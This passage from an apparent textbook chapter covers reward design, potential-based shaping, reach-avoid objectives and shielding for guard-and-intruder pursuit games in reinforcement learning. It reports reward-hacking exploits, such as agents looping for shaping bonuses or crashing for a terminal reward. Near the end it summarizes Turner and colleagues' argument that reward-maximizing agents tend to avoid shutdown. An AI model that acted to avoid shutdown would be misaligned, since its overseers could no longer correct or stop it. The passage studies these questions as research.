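The designer also has to choose which event to reward. Consider three possible rewards for the guard on the 5 × 5 board: 10 for catching the intruder, 1 for every step that ends with the target clear, or 1 for every step that ends with the intruder within two cells. With the usual limit of 20 steps, four ways of playing would earn:

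| What the guard does | Reward for capture | Reward for a clear target | Reward for closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets within two cells on step 3 and catches the intruder on step 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Stands on the target while the intruder keeps its distance | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows the intruder closely from step 3 without catching it | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Follows the intruder closely from step 3 until it enters the target on step 12 | 0 | 11 | 10 |

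The reward for capture encourages the guard to chase, but it does not distinguish a successful defence from a breach. A guard trained this way may leave the target unguarded to attempt an unlikely capture.

Rewarding the guard while the target stays clear has the opposite fault. A capture ends the episode and stops the reward, so the guard collects four times as much by letting the intruder roam. An early capture would be the better choice only with a capture bonus of more than 15. A single penalty for a breach would avoid this problem but give the guard no reason to prefer a capture to a stand-off.

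Under the reward for closeness, even the guard that lets the intruder in earns more than the guard that catches it. This reward encourages tracking, which means following the intruder for as long as possible. It can still be useful early in training, when a guard that moves at random rarely catches anything and would otherwise get no feedback.

Penalizing distance instead of rewarding closeness reverses the incentive to prolong the chase, because each step spent away from the evader now lowers the agent's total reward. But the distance penalty also acts as a per-step penalty, so it can make crashing early attractive.

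Designers also choose whether to reward an agent when its opponent has an accident. In a zero-sum game, each player gains from whatever harms the other, so a pursuer can win by driving the evader into a wall. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains two drones against each other but gives neither a reward when the other fails, so that they learn to pursue and evade instead of forcing crashes. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and minimax values no longer fully describe it.

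*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same rule to a team of pursuers and also penalizes a pursuer for being far from the evader. Mild penalties for collisions between pursuers made them slower to learn tactics in which the team spreads out, so the researchers imposed a large penalty and ended the episode after such a collision. They used a mild collision penalty for duels between two drones, which have no teammates to hit.

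### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A reward for moving closer is a form of *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up or steer learning. The simplest version gives the pursuer a reward of 1 whenever it gets closer to the evader and nothing when it moves away. A pursuer can exploit this by stepping back and forth forever. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a similar failure in a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

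Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to prevent this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent therefore pays back what it gained if it returns to a less promising state. Over an episode of n steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the discounted extra rewards add up to

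γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so the agent cannot change it by playing differently.

For example, let a pursuer's potential be minus its distance from the evader, with γ = 0.9. Moving from a distance of 4 to 3 earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and moving back to 4 earns 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6. With the second reward discounted, the total is 0.76. A pursuer that stays at a distance of 4 for two steps also earns 0.76, so moving back and forth gains nothing extra. Over a complete episode, the discounted extra rewards total 4 in either case.

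In a table of Q-values, shaping lowers the correct value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. Shaping also lowers the value of any policy in state s by Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping can guarantee this unless the designer knows more about the task.

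Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose Q-values start at the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at how good each state is. The ideal guess would be the state's true value, which would leave the agent very little to learn. On a board small enough to solve exactly, the designer could take the true values from the solution, but would then have little need for a learning agent.

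The potential has to be zero at the end of the episode because a pursuit game can end in several ways. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1. The same could happen to a guard if the designer gave different potentials to a capture and a breach.

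The rule also applies to time limits. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 20 steps, the leftover term is still 82% of the last state's potential, which is enough to influence where a guard learns to be when time runs out.

Grześ also reports that the guarantee extends to stochastic games. If both the guard and the intruder are learning, potential-based shaping does not change the set of Nash equilibria, again provided that the potential is zero at the end. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach if the game has several.

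### Crashes during training

The guarantee covers the best policy, but an agent can do a lot of damage before it finds that policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) studied this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, using 9 × 9 boards and a single agent that saw only part of the board. On one kind of board, a line of lava with a single opening separated the agent from the goal, and stepping into the lava ended the episode without a reward. The researchers trained the agent with PPO, a common method for training neural-network policies.

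One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest open path. Both equaled −1 at the start and rose to 0 at the goal. The shortest-path potential sped up learning on the lava boards. The straight-line potential did not clearly help, and it more than doubled lava deaths early in training.

The rule about final states helps explain the deaths. Because the potential is negative during the episode and zero at the end, any final step brings a positive extra reward, even a step into the lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earns about 0.5 with the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Unlike a well-trained agent, one that still moves almost at random has not learned that reaching the goal earns the same shaping total plus the real reward.

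The same would apply to a pursuer whose potential is minus its distance from the evader. If it crashes far from the evader, it gets a large extra reward for the last step. Adding a constant to make all the potentials positive would turn that reward into a penalty, but it would also penalize the final step of a successful capture and so weaken the signal for success.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus for progress with no penalty for moving back. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. Moving to a neighbouring cell and back takes six actions, including the turns. Repeating this forever has a discounted value of about 2.0, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

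Even with the shortest-path potential, some agents with a narrower 5 × 5 view got stuck in loops on boards with a wall instead of lava, and never learned. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small positive reward an agent gets for standing still far from the goal, such as the 0.76 that the pursuer gained by waiting. But the loops persisted after the researchers shifted the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

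### An adversary that learns to collide

The danger in these experiments stayed in one place, but Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, tested shaping against a moving adversary. A Q-learning agent had to cross a 6 × 6 board from one corner to the opposite corner. It received −1 per step, 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for a collision. An episode ended at the goal, after a collision or after 100 steps. The shortest route takes ten moves and earns a total reward of 91.

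Two of the adversaries patrolled a fixed route of three or five cells near the goal. The third used Q-learning, started in the same corner as the agent and received a reward of 100 for each collision. The researchers averaged their results over 50 runs of 2,000 episodes each.

When the agent could not see its surroundings, it collided with the learning adversary in 86% of episodes by the end of training, compared with 40% for the three-cell patrol and 20% for the five-cell patrol. When it could see the neighbouring cells, the rates fell to 41%, 7% and 0%. The learning adversary was no more dangerous when it could see its surroundings. Its advantage came from learning to predict the agent's moves, so the researchers used the version that could not see in the rest of the study.

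They then tried three defences against it. Two were potential-based shaping, with potentials based on the distance to the goal and on the share of past visits to a cell that did not end in a collision. The third changed the agent's choice of action. If its best move led into the adversary's cell, it made its second-best move instead. The return in the table is the average over all 2,000 episodes:

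| Defence | Collision rate at the end of training | Average return per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | −104 |
| Shaping by distance to the goal | 5% | 23 |
| Shaping by past collisions | 30% | −63 |
| Second-best move | 0% | −100 |

The last defence prevented almost all collisions and would have ranked first on collision rate alone, but the agent stopped reaching the goal. Its average return was −100, the same as for an episode that runs to the 100-step limit. An immediate collision gives about the same return, so the return alone cannot distinguish an agent that crashes at once from one that avoids collisions until time runs out.

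Shaping by distance was the only defence that improved safety and still got the agent to the goal. Since this kind of shaping does not change the best reply to a fixed adversary, it probably helped by teaching the agent to head for the goal sooner, which gave the adversary fewer chances to learn how to block it. But the 5% rate is for the adversary that trained alongside the agent. The researchers did not freeze the agent and train a new adversary against it, as Littman did in grid soccer, so the agent may be easier to exploit than the rate suggests.

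Nouwou Mindom and colleagues attribute the other potential's poor result to the adversary's movement, which makes a cell's past record a bad guide to its present danger. The formula is also flawed because it multiplies the share of safe visits by the cell's ordinary reward, which is −1 for most cells. A cell with no collisions then has a potential of −1, and a cell with collisions on half its visits has −0.5, so the shaping favours the more dangerous cell.

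Finally, the researchers used a model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a mathematical model of a system. It calculated that the agent had a 10% chance of reaching the goal within 100 steps with distance shaping, and no chance with either of the other defences or with no defence. The researchers concluded that the agent was not safe in any of the four cases.

The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with the average return of 23. Every failed episode returns −100 or less, so without extra rewards from the shaping, the agent would have had to reach the goal in at least 64% of episodes to average that much. The model has only 36 states, one for each cell the agent could occupy, and leaves out the adversary's position. Because the danger in the game depends on that position, the model's probabilities are weak evidence about the game.

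### Letting an algorithm set the incentives

In all these studies, the designer chose the rewards, watched what the agents learned and adjusted the rewards if necessary. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zheng, King and Lu, 2026) automates this process. In its test game, Sentinel-Intruder, a guard tries to catch an intruder on a 5 × 5 board before the intruder reaches a target in the bottom right corner. The guard starts in the top right corner and the intruder in a random cell near the top left. Both move at the same time, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. If the guard catches the intruder, the guard receives 10 and the intruder −10. If the intruder reaches the target first, it receives 10 and the guard −10.

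Six cells on the right side of the board are restricted. The guard can enter them, but the designer wants it to stay out, as if they were dangerous or private. The ±10 rewards don't depend on whether the guard enters these cells, so this is a specification problem like those in "AI Safety Gridworlds".

The method has two levels. At the inner level, the guard and the intruder play a game with the reward

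r_env + 0.05 × r_x

Here r_env is the reward for winning or losing, and r_x is an incentive between 0 and 1 that depends on the positions and both players' moves. A small neural network with weights x calculates the incentive. At the outer level, an algorithm adjusts x to minimize the expected number of times the guard enters a restricted cell when both players are at equilibrium.

The algorithm has to account for the equilibrium because the incentive affects both players. The inner game is zero-sum, so the intruder loses whatever the guard gains from the incentive. If the guard earned less in the restricted cells, the intruder would have a reason to lure it into them. An incentive that works against a fixed intruder could therefore fail once the intruder adapts.

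Solving the inner game completely after every small change to x would take too long. Zheng, King and Lu's algorithm, PANDA, instead improves everything together:

1. It estimates how much each player could gain by changing its policy alone, as in the measure of exploitability, and adds the two gains together.
2. It adjusts both policies to reduce the number of visits to restricted cells plus a weight λ times that sum. The second part keeps the policies close to what competing players would really do.
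3. After ten rounds of these two steps, it changes x slightly in the direction that should reduce the visits, and starts again.

Without the term in λ, the algorithm could choose a guard that stays out of the restricted cells whatever happens to the target. In a separate test on a small random game, policies were still far from equilibrium with λ = 1 but came close to it with λ = 4 or 10, although λ = 10 gave the designer a slightly worse result. The researchers used λ = 4 in Sentinel-Intruder.

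They also gave both players a small bonus for randomness in their moves, which ensures that each setting of x leads to exactly one equilibrium. The outer level can then predict how the players will respond to a change in incentives.

The incentive is weak. It is worth at most 0.05 per step, or about 0.9 over a full episode with a discount of 0.99, while the difference between winning and losing is 20. It can change the guard's route when two routes are about equally good, but it can offset a drop of only about five percentage points in the chance of winning. This limits how much the incentives can weaken the guard's protection of the target. It also means the guard will still enter a restricted cell when that clearly improves its chances of a capture.

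For the same number of sampled episodes, PANDA led to fewer visits to restricted cells than three earlier methods on both the 5 × 5 board and a 20 × 20 board. All the methods came close to equilibrium, so PANDA did not gain its advantage by solving the inner game badly. The results are averages over only three runs per board.

The researchers compare algorithms for setting incentives but do not test a guard with a fixed penalty for each restricted cell, so it is unclear how much the two-level method gains over a penalty chosen by hand. They report the visits and the distance from equilibrium, but not how often the intruder reached the target. The equilibrium is for the game with the added incentives, so a guard that plays it well could still be somewhat easier to beat in the original game.

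## What should count as failure, and when should the episode end?

Besides setting the rewards, the designer of a pursuit game has to decide which events count as success or failure and which of them end the episode. On the guard's 5 × 5 board, the guard can keep the intruder from ever reaching the target without catching it, for example by never leaving the target. If play continues after a breach, the guard can also let the intruder in on step 6 and still catch it on step 9.

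Computer scientists call a requirement that something never happen, such as the evader being caught, a *safety* property. A requirement that something eventually happen, such as the pursuer making a catch, is a *liveness* property. A safety property fails at the first breach, but we can't say it has held until the episode ends. A single catch satisfies the liveness property, so the pursuer fails only if the episode ends without one. A longer time limit therefore makes catching easier and holding out harder.

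A third objective is to catch the intruder before it reaches the target. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026) uses this objective in a game with one defender and two attackers on a plane. An attacker leaves the game when it reaches the target, so the defender can't catch it afterward. The defender's score is the number of attackers it catches in time.

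Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of objective, known as *reach-avoid*, in which an agent must reach one set of states without first entering another. They point out that solving the reaching and avoiding problems separately does not solve the combined problem. A guard facing two intruders may be able to hold the target by standing on it, or catch one intruder by leaving it, but have no policy that does both. Conversely, a guard that is bound to lose the target in ten steps still succeeds if it can catch the intruder in three.

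### From a formula to a reward

Adalat and colleagues distinguish such objectives by writing each one as a formula. Their Guard Gridworld, also called Stochastic Pursuit-Evasion, has one guard and one or two intruders on a slippery grid, where each move can fail to go as intended with a probability that depends on the agent's role. The same policies can therefore produce different episodes. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

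In the *classic* task, the guard must keep the goal clear throughout, while an intruder must reach the goal at some point and never collide. In the *capture* task, the guard must make contact with an intruder at some point, while an intruder must avoid the guard and every other collision. The formulas use linear temporal logic, in which F means "at some point", G means "at every point", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and":

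| Task | Guard's objective | Intruder's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | G ¬goal reached | F goal reached ∧ G ¬collision |
| Capture | F contact | G ¬contact ∧ G ¬collision |

Each agent has a threshold, the lowest acceptable probability of meeting its objective. Under the classic objectives, both sides fail if an intruder collides and then reaches the goal, so the objectives are not exact opposites.

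A program turns each formula into an automaton that serves as the monitor. For the intruder's classic objective, the automaton changes between its three states as follows:

| Present state | Nothing happens | Goal reached, no collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Undecided | Met | Failed |
| Met | Met | Met | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

When the episode ends, the intruder receives 1 if the automaton is in the state "met" and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability of meeting the objective, so maximizing undiscounted return also maximizes that probability. The reward can depend on when the episode ends. An intruder that reaches the goal on step 30 and bumps into the guard on step 31 receives 1 if the episode ended when it reached the goal, and 0 if play continued.

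Adalat and colleagues also wrote rewards by hand. In the classic task, the intruder received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, which can favour different behaviour from the formula. Suppose an attack has a 0.3 probability of reaching the goal without a collision and otherwise ends in one. Its expected return under the handwritten rewards is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the intruder does better by staying away and earning 0. Under the formula, attacking is worth 0.3 and staying away is worth 0. The formula treats a collision as no worse than doing nothing, and after a first collision it gives the intruder no reason to avoid a second.

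A single reward at the end of 100 steps also gives a learner little to learn from. Some versions of the learners therefore reuse each recorded stretch of play with a different starting state for the automaton. An intruder that reaches the goal after an earlier collision earns nothing, but the same moves would have earned 1 if the automaton had started that stretch in "undecided", and the agent learns from both cases.

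### What the agents achieved

The learners included independent Q-learning, independent PPO, and versions of both that estimate how opponents will respond to each action. Nash-Q did not finish any of the pursuit tasks within the 96-hour limit. Adalat and colleagues proved convergence for tabular Nash-Q, so their proof does not cover the policies in their pursuit results.

They trained each learner five times, for about 1 million steps with one intruder and 1.5 million with two. They then tested each set of trained policies on 1,000 new episodes. For each task, they selected the learner whose best agent had the highest success rate:

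| Task | Agent | Required | Achieved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, one intruder | Guard | 10% | 97.9% | 93.6–99.3% |
| | Intruder | 75% | 2.0% | 0.7–6.3% |
| Capture, one intruder | Guard | 30% | 0.0% | 0.0–4.3% |
| | Intruder | 50% | 100.0% | 95.7–100.0% |
| Classic, two intruders | Guard | 50% | 1.1% | 0.0–5.4% |
| | Each intruder | 10% | 97.5% | 93.2–99.3% |
| Capture, two intruders | Guard | 5% | 3.0% | 0.2–7.3% |
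| | Each intruder | 80% | 96.9% | 92.6–99.8% |

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent results is likely to be from the true probability. At 95% confidence, the margin on either side is

√( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

or about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 episodes. In the capture task with two intruders, the guard's interval includes the required 5%, so the test does not settle whether the guard meets its requirement. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,600 episodes per run.

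The guard's success in the classic task fell from 98% to 1% with a second intruder, but the way learners were selected may have exaggerated the fall. With one intruder, the guard was the most successful agent, so the selection favoured a learner with a strong guard, whereas with two it favoured a learner with strong intruders. The single intruder also fell far short of its own requirement, so the 98% alone does not show whether the guard was strong or the intruder weak.

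To look for such weaknesses, Adalat and colleagues froze every agent except one, trained that agent further and measured how much it gained. They added up all the agents' gains, whereas exploitability counts only the largest. The totals were at most 0.008 on the four pursuit tasks, well below the 0.05 they treated as negligible. But the extra training was short, and with one intruder they measured the gains over only 64 episodes. Their formula for the sampling error gives a margin of about 0.37 for two agents and 64 episodes. They acknowledge that small scores do not establish that the policies are stable.

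### A requirement that training cannot meet

In the capture task with one intruder, the check clearly missed an improvement available to the guard. Adalat and colleagues calculated a minimax value of about 0.130 for the guard, but the trained guard caught the intruder in practically no episodes. Even if its true rate was 4.3%, the top of the interval, it could have gained almost 9 percentage points by switching to the minimax policy, yet the check found a gain of zero.

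Better training could therefore have raised the guard's success rate to 13%, but not to the required 30% at an equilibrium, because the intruder also has a minimax policy, which limits any guard to 13%. If the trained guard caught the intruder in 25% of episodes, the intruder could raise its escape rate from 75% to at least 87% by switching to its minimax policy. That gain of at least 12 points exceeds the tolerance of 5, so the two policies would not be close enough to equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out any catch rate above 18%, which is 13% plus the tolerance.

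A guard might still catch a careless intruder more than 30% of the time. To make 30% possible against a good intruder, the designer would have to change the game, perhaps by adding a guard or allowing more steps. It would be hard to tell from the training results alone whether the requirement was impossible or the guard had learned poorly, and in this case both were true. If the board is small enough to solve, the designer can calculate the minimax value before training to see whether the requirement is achievable.

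### Discounting favours early success

Adalat and colleagues trained the pursuit agents with a discount factor of 0.99 but measured their success without a discount. If every episode lasts 100 steps and the reward comes at the end, the discount doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies the reward for every success by the same 0.99¹⁰⁰. If success ends the episode early, the discount gives quicker successes more weight, so training can favour a policy that succeeds sooner but less often.

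Suppose one policy catches the intruder with probability 0.7, always after 5 steps, and another with probability 0.9, always after 40 steps. Their discounted returns are

0.7 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.666 and 0.9 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.602

The agent therefore prefers the first policy, although that policy fails three times as often. It prefers the second only if the discount factor is above about 0.993.

For a policy that succeeds with probability p within a time limit of H steps, Adalat and colleagues prove that the discounted return lies between γᴴp and p. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, γᴴ is about 0.37, so a policy that always succeeds could have a return anywhere between 0.37 and 1. To keep the difference between the return and the success probability below some amount ξ for every policy, it is enough to choose

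γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

Keeping the difference within 5 percentage points over 100 steps requires a γ of at least about 0.9995. Setting γ to 1 removes the bias completely and is safe here because every episode ends.

The bias affects the two sides differently. In the capture task, if contact ends the episode, the guard can succeed at different times, so discounting gives it a reason to prefer an early gamble. The intruder succeeds only by surviving until step 100, so all its successes are discounted equally. In the classic task, the intruder has the reason to hurry.

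A discounted value still indicates whether success is possible. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for any fixed policy, the discounted value of arriving safely is positive in exactly the states where the undiscounted probability is positive. To correct the size of the value, *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a compensation factor based only on successful episodes. Dividing each return in the example by the average discount on its successes recovers 0.7 and 0.9.

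*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) rewrites the probability of success within a time limit as an ordinary sum of rewards, so standard learning algorithms can estimate that probability.

### What happens after a failure

A sum of rewards can make up for a failure with a later success. If a guard earns 1 for a catch and loses 0.1 for a breach, letting the intruder in and then catching it is worth 0.9, almost as much as a clean catch. The reach-avoid method of Hsu and colleagues prevents this by scoring an episode by its worst moment up to the time of success:

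V = min over τ of max { l(s_τ), max over κ ≤ τ of g(s_κ) }

Here l is zero or less exactly when the agent has reached its goal, and g is positive exactly when it is in a failure state. The minimum picks the best time τ to stop, and the maximum keeps any earlier failure in the score. V is zero or less only if the agent reaches its goal without failing first.

For example, let l be the guard's distance from the intruder, and let g be 0.5 minus the intruder's distance from the target. Suppose l is 3, 2, 1 and 0 on successive steps, while the intruder's distance from the target is 2, 1, 0 and 1. The guard catches the intruder on the last step, but the intruder reached the target one step earlier, when g was 0.5, so V is 0.5 and the episode is a failure. If the intruder had stopped one cell short of the target, V would be 0 and the catch would count.

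Hsu and colleagues compared this reach-avoid score with an ordinary sum of rewards and penalties in a simple task. A particle moving steadily upwards could steer only sideways and had to reach a target box without touching three obstacles. The sum added 1 for reaching the target and subtracted either 0.1 or 1 for failure, and an episode ended only at the outer boundary. The particle did not learn to avoid the obstacles reliably with the smaller penalty. It did much better with the larger one, but often passed close to the obstacles. The reach-avoid method had a higher final success rate than the sum with the larger penalty, and learned much faster than the sum with the smaller one.

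The next experiment used a harder course with two thin obstacles and varied the ending rule. When play continued after a collision, training on the sum of rewards produced correct behavior only near the target. Ending the episode at a collision helped, especially at the sides of the course, but the particle still failed to steer around the obstacles in the middle. The reach-avoid method produced correct behavior almost everywhere. Some of its advantage may come from the discount, which in the first experiment was 0.9999 for the reach-avoid method and 0.95 for the sum. At 0.95, a reward 40 steps away is discounted to 13% of its value.

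An agent trained on the right objective can still learn a poor policy, as Hsu and colleagues found in a game between two simulated cars. An attacker tried to reach a circle before a defender caught it. The researchers took 500 starting positions from which the attacker had beaten the trained defender, and searched through fixed sequences of moves for a better defence. They found one in 33% of cases. In one example, the trained defender chased the attacker at once, when it would have done better to block the attacker's way to the circle.

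*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) records past failures in the state. A flag switches on at the first failure and stays on, and the agent succeeds only if it reaches the goal with the flag off. The method also adds a budget for costs such as energy, because a weighted sum of success and cost can favour the wrong policy. If a catch earns 10 points and each move loses 1, a guard will ignore an intruder 12 moves away even if its task is to catch every intruder. The method reached the goal about as often as the best existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost.

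Ending the episode at a failure has much the same effect as the flag, since no later success can count. But it also cancels any later penalties, so step penalties can make crashing attractive. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem in a method where violations only raise the probability of ending the episode. The method scales down rewards and penalties by that probability. If a step has a task reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, a violation that raises the probability from 0 to 0.5 changes the total from −1 to −0.5, so the agent gains from it. The paper proposes using only nonnegative rewards, so that a violation can never increase the return. With such rewards, a guard may instead have a reason to prolong the episode, for example if it earns a point for every step with the target clear.

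Another remedy is to let the clock run after a failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes unsafe states *absorbing*, which means that the agent stays there for good and pays a cost C on every step. If a fatal mistake leads to an unsafe state within H steps, safe actions are always better when

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step. For the pursuer whose rewards range from −0.1 to 9.9 per step, with γ = 0.99, C has to be above 0.2 if a mistake causes a crash at once, and above about 1.16 if the crash can come ten steps later. These costs are small because the pursuer pays them forever.

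A stricter ending rule can also make learning harder, because the agent sees little of what comes after its first mistake. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, compares soft constraints with hard ones that can end the episode. Under the hard constraints, an algorithm that adjusts its safety penalty during training learned a safe policy in only one environment, where it climbed down a cave without falling. Two other algorithms jumped there, collecting a small reward for the start of the fall before the episode ended.

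If the only signal is failure, an agent may not learn to recognize safety. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) describes a network trained to estimate the chance that a simulated hopping robot would stay upright. The training target was 0 after a fall and otherwise the network's estimate for the next state, with no discount and no state that counted as success. The network classified every state as unsafe, and training did not correct this because an estimate of 0 everywhere satisfies the rule. A guard that has to keep an intruder out also needs a success signal, such as a reward for reaching the time limit with the target clear.

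### Why most reward functions favour avoiding capture

If capture ends the game, an agent may have a reason to avoid it even if its designer never meant to reward survival. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with Pac-Man. They keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the usual score with other reward functions. In their example, Pac-Man runs into a ghost if it goes left, and enters a "game over" state that lasts forever. If it goes another way, it can still reach thousands of different long-run outcomes. The argument has three steps:

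1. Suppose Pac-Man maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time. Rewards along the way then make no difference, and only the state or cycle of states in which it ends up matters.
2. Take any reward function for which "game over" is the best outcome. Swap its reward with that of a state in which Pac-Man could stay alive forever. Under the new reward function, survival is better than "game over".
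3. Every reward function that favours dying therefore has a different partner that favours survival. Among all the ways of rearranging a set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour survival as death.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the counting argument. Suppose the only outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and surviving is better in the other four. With 1,000 ways to survive and a different reward for each outcome, death is best in only one in every 1,001 possible orders.

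"Most" here refers to arrangements of rewards, and designers do not choose among these at random. Few arrangements give the final state the highest reward, but a designer creates one by making the evader lose 0.1 on every step until capture and nothing afterwards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also receives no reward after a terminal state, so the swap in the second step is not available. Avoiding capture is then best in the long run if the evader can settle somewhere with a positive average reward, and capture is best if every alternative has a negative average. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some arrangements are more likely than others.

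The proof also assumes a finite Markov decision process and an agent that plays optimally. The ghosts must follow fixed rules, so the result does not directly cover an evader whose pursuer is also learning. It does not cover an agent that heavily discounts future rewards either, since that agent might accept capture in exchange for a cherry next to the ghost.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the agent does not have to be optimal, as long as changing the settings of its decision procedure, such as its rewards, can redirect it from death to the other outcomes. An agent that runs into the ghost whatever its rewards are does not meet this condition. They also caution that a reward function may not describe what a trained agent pursues, because training uses rewards to adjust the policy without ensuring that the agent will seek them in new situations.

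Turner and colleagues are mainly interested in shutdown, which a designer can represent as a terminal state, like capture. They argue that agents maximizing average reward would tend to avoid shutdown for the same reason. The argument depends on the ending rule. If a ghost only sent Pac-Man back to the start, the agent could still reach all the same long-run outcomes, so a capture would not lower the best possible average reward.

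## Can an agent be kept safe while it is still learning?

A penalty can teach an agent to avoid collisions, but only after the agent has collided. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning, for example, requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including those that cause collisions. An agent may therefore collide many times before it learns a policy that always avoids collisions.

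Suppose a guard explores by moving at random on 5% of its steps, and in each position one of its five moves would cause a collision. Each step then has a 1% chance of a collision, and a 20-step episode has an 18% chance. Over 10,000 training episodes the guard collides about 1,800 times, even if every move it chooses deliberately is safe. In a simulation these collisions only waste computing time, but they could wreck real robots.

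*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) counted such failures in six grid games where the agent sees only part of the state. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes per game with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for neural-network policies. On average, they broke the safety rule in 3,153 episodes during training and another 1,023 times afterwards.

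The experiments with independent Q-learners showed that larger penalties do not reliably prevent collisions. A *shield* blocks dangerous moves before the agent makes them.

### Building a shield

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The designer models the board, with its states, its moves and the probability of each result. The model can leave out the rewards and anything else that does not affect safety.
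2. A program computes the risk of every action in every state.
3. The designer sets a threshold, the highest acceptable risk.
4. While the agent trains, the shield looks up the present state and blocks or replaces any action whose risk is above the threshold.

The risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, h − 1)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and h is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, which can be unlimited. V(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of failure the agent can achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. If there is an opponent, V is the lowest probability of failure the agent can guarantee against the worst opponent. When players take turns and nothing is random, every risk is 0 or 1, and the program can compute these values by working backwards from the failures.

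For example, suppose the guard and the intruder take turns on the 5 × 5 board, with no step limit. The guard is at (3, 4), just below the target, the intruder is beside the guard at (2, 4), and it is the guard's turn. Each time the guard tries to move, there is a 10% chance that it stays where it is. Staying put always works, and so do the intruder's moves. The failure condition is the intruder entering the target while the guard is elsewhere.

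Consider first what happens if the guard is still at (3, 4) when the intruder moves. The intruder's best move is up to (2, 5), next to the target. The guard then has to step onto the target, which works 90% of the time, and it can stay there forever. If the step fails, the intruder gets in. The value of this position is therefore 0.1, and the risks of the guard's five actions are:

| Guard's action | Failure probability if the move works | If the move fails | Risk |
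|---|---|---|---|
| Left, catching the intruder | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Up, onto the target | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Stay | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| Right | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 |
| Down | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 |

Moving right or down is so risky because it leaves the guard two moves from the target, and the intruder can go up and into the target before the guard gets back.

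With a threshold of 0.05, the shield allows the guard to catch the intruder or step onto the target, and blocks the other three actions. With a threshold of 0.1, it also allows the guard to stay. With a threshold of 0.005, no action qualifies. A shield cannot make a position safe if every move is dangerous, so Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the least risky actions, and the guard can still move left or up.

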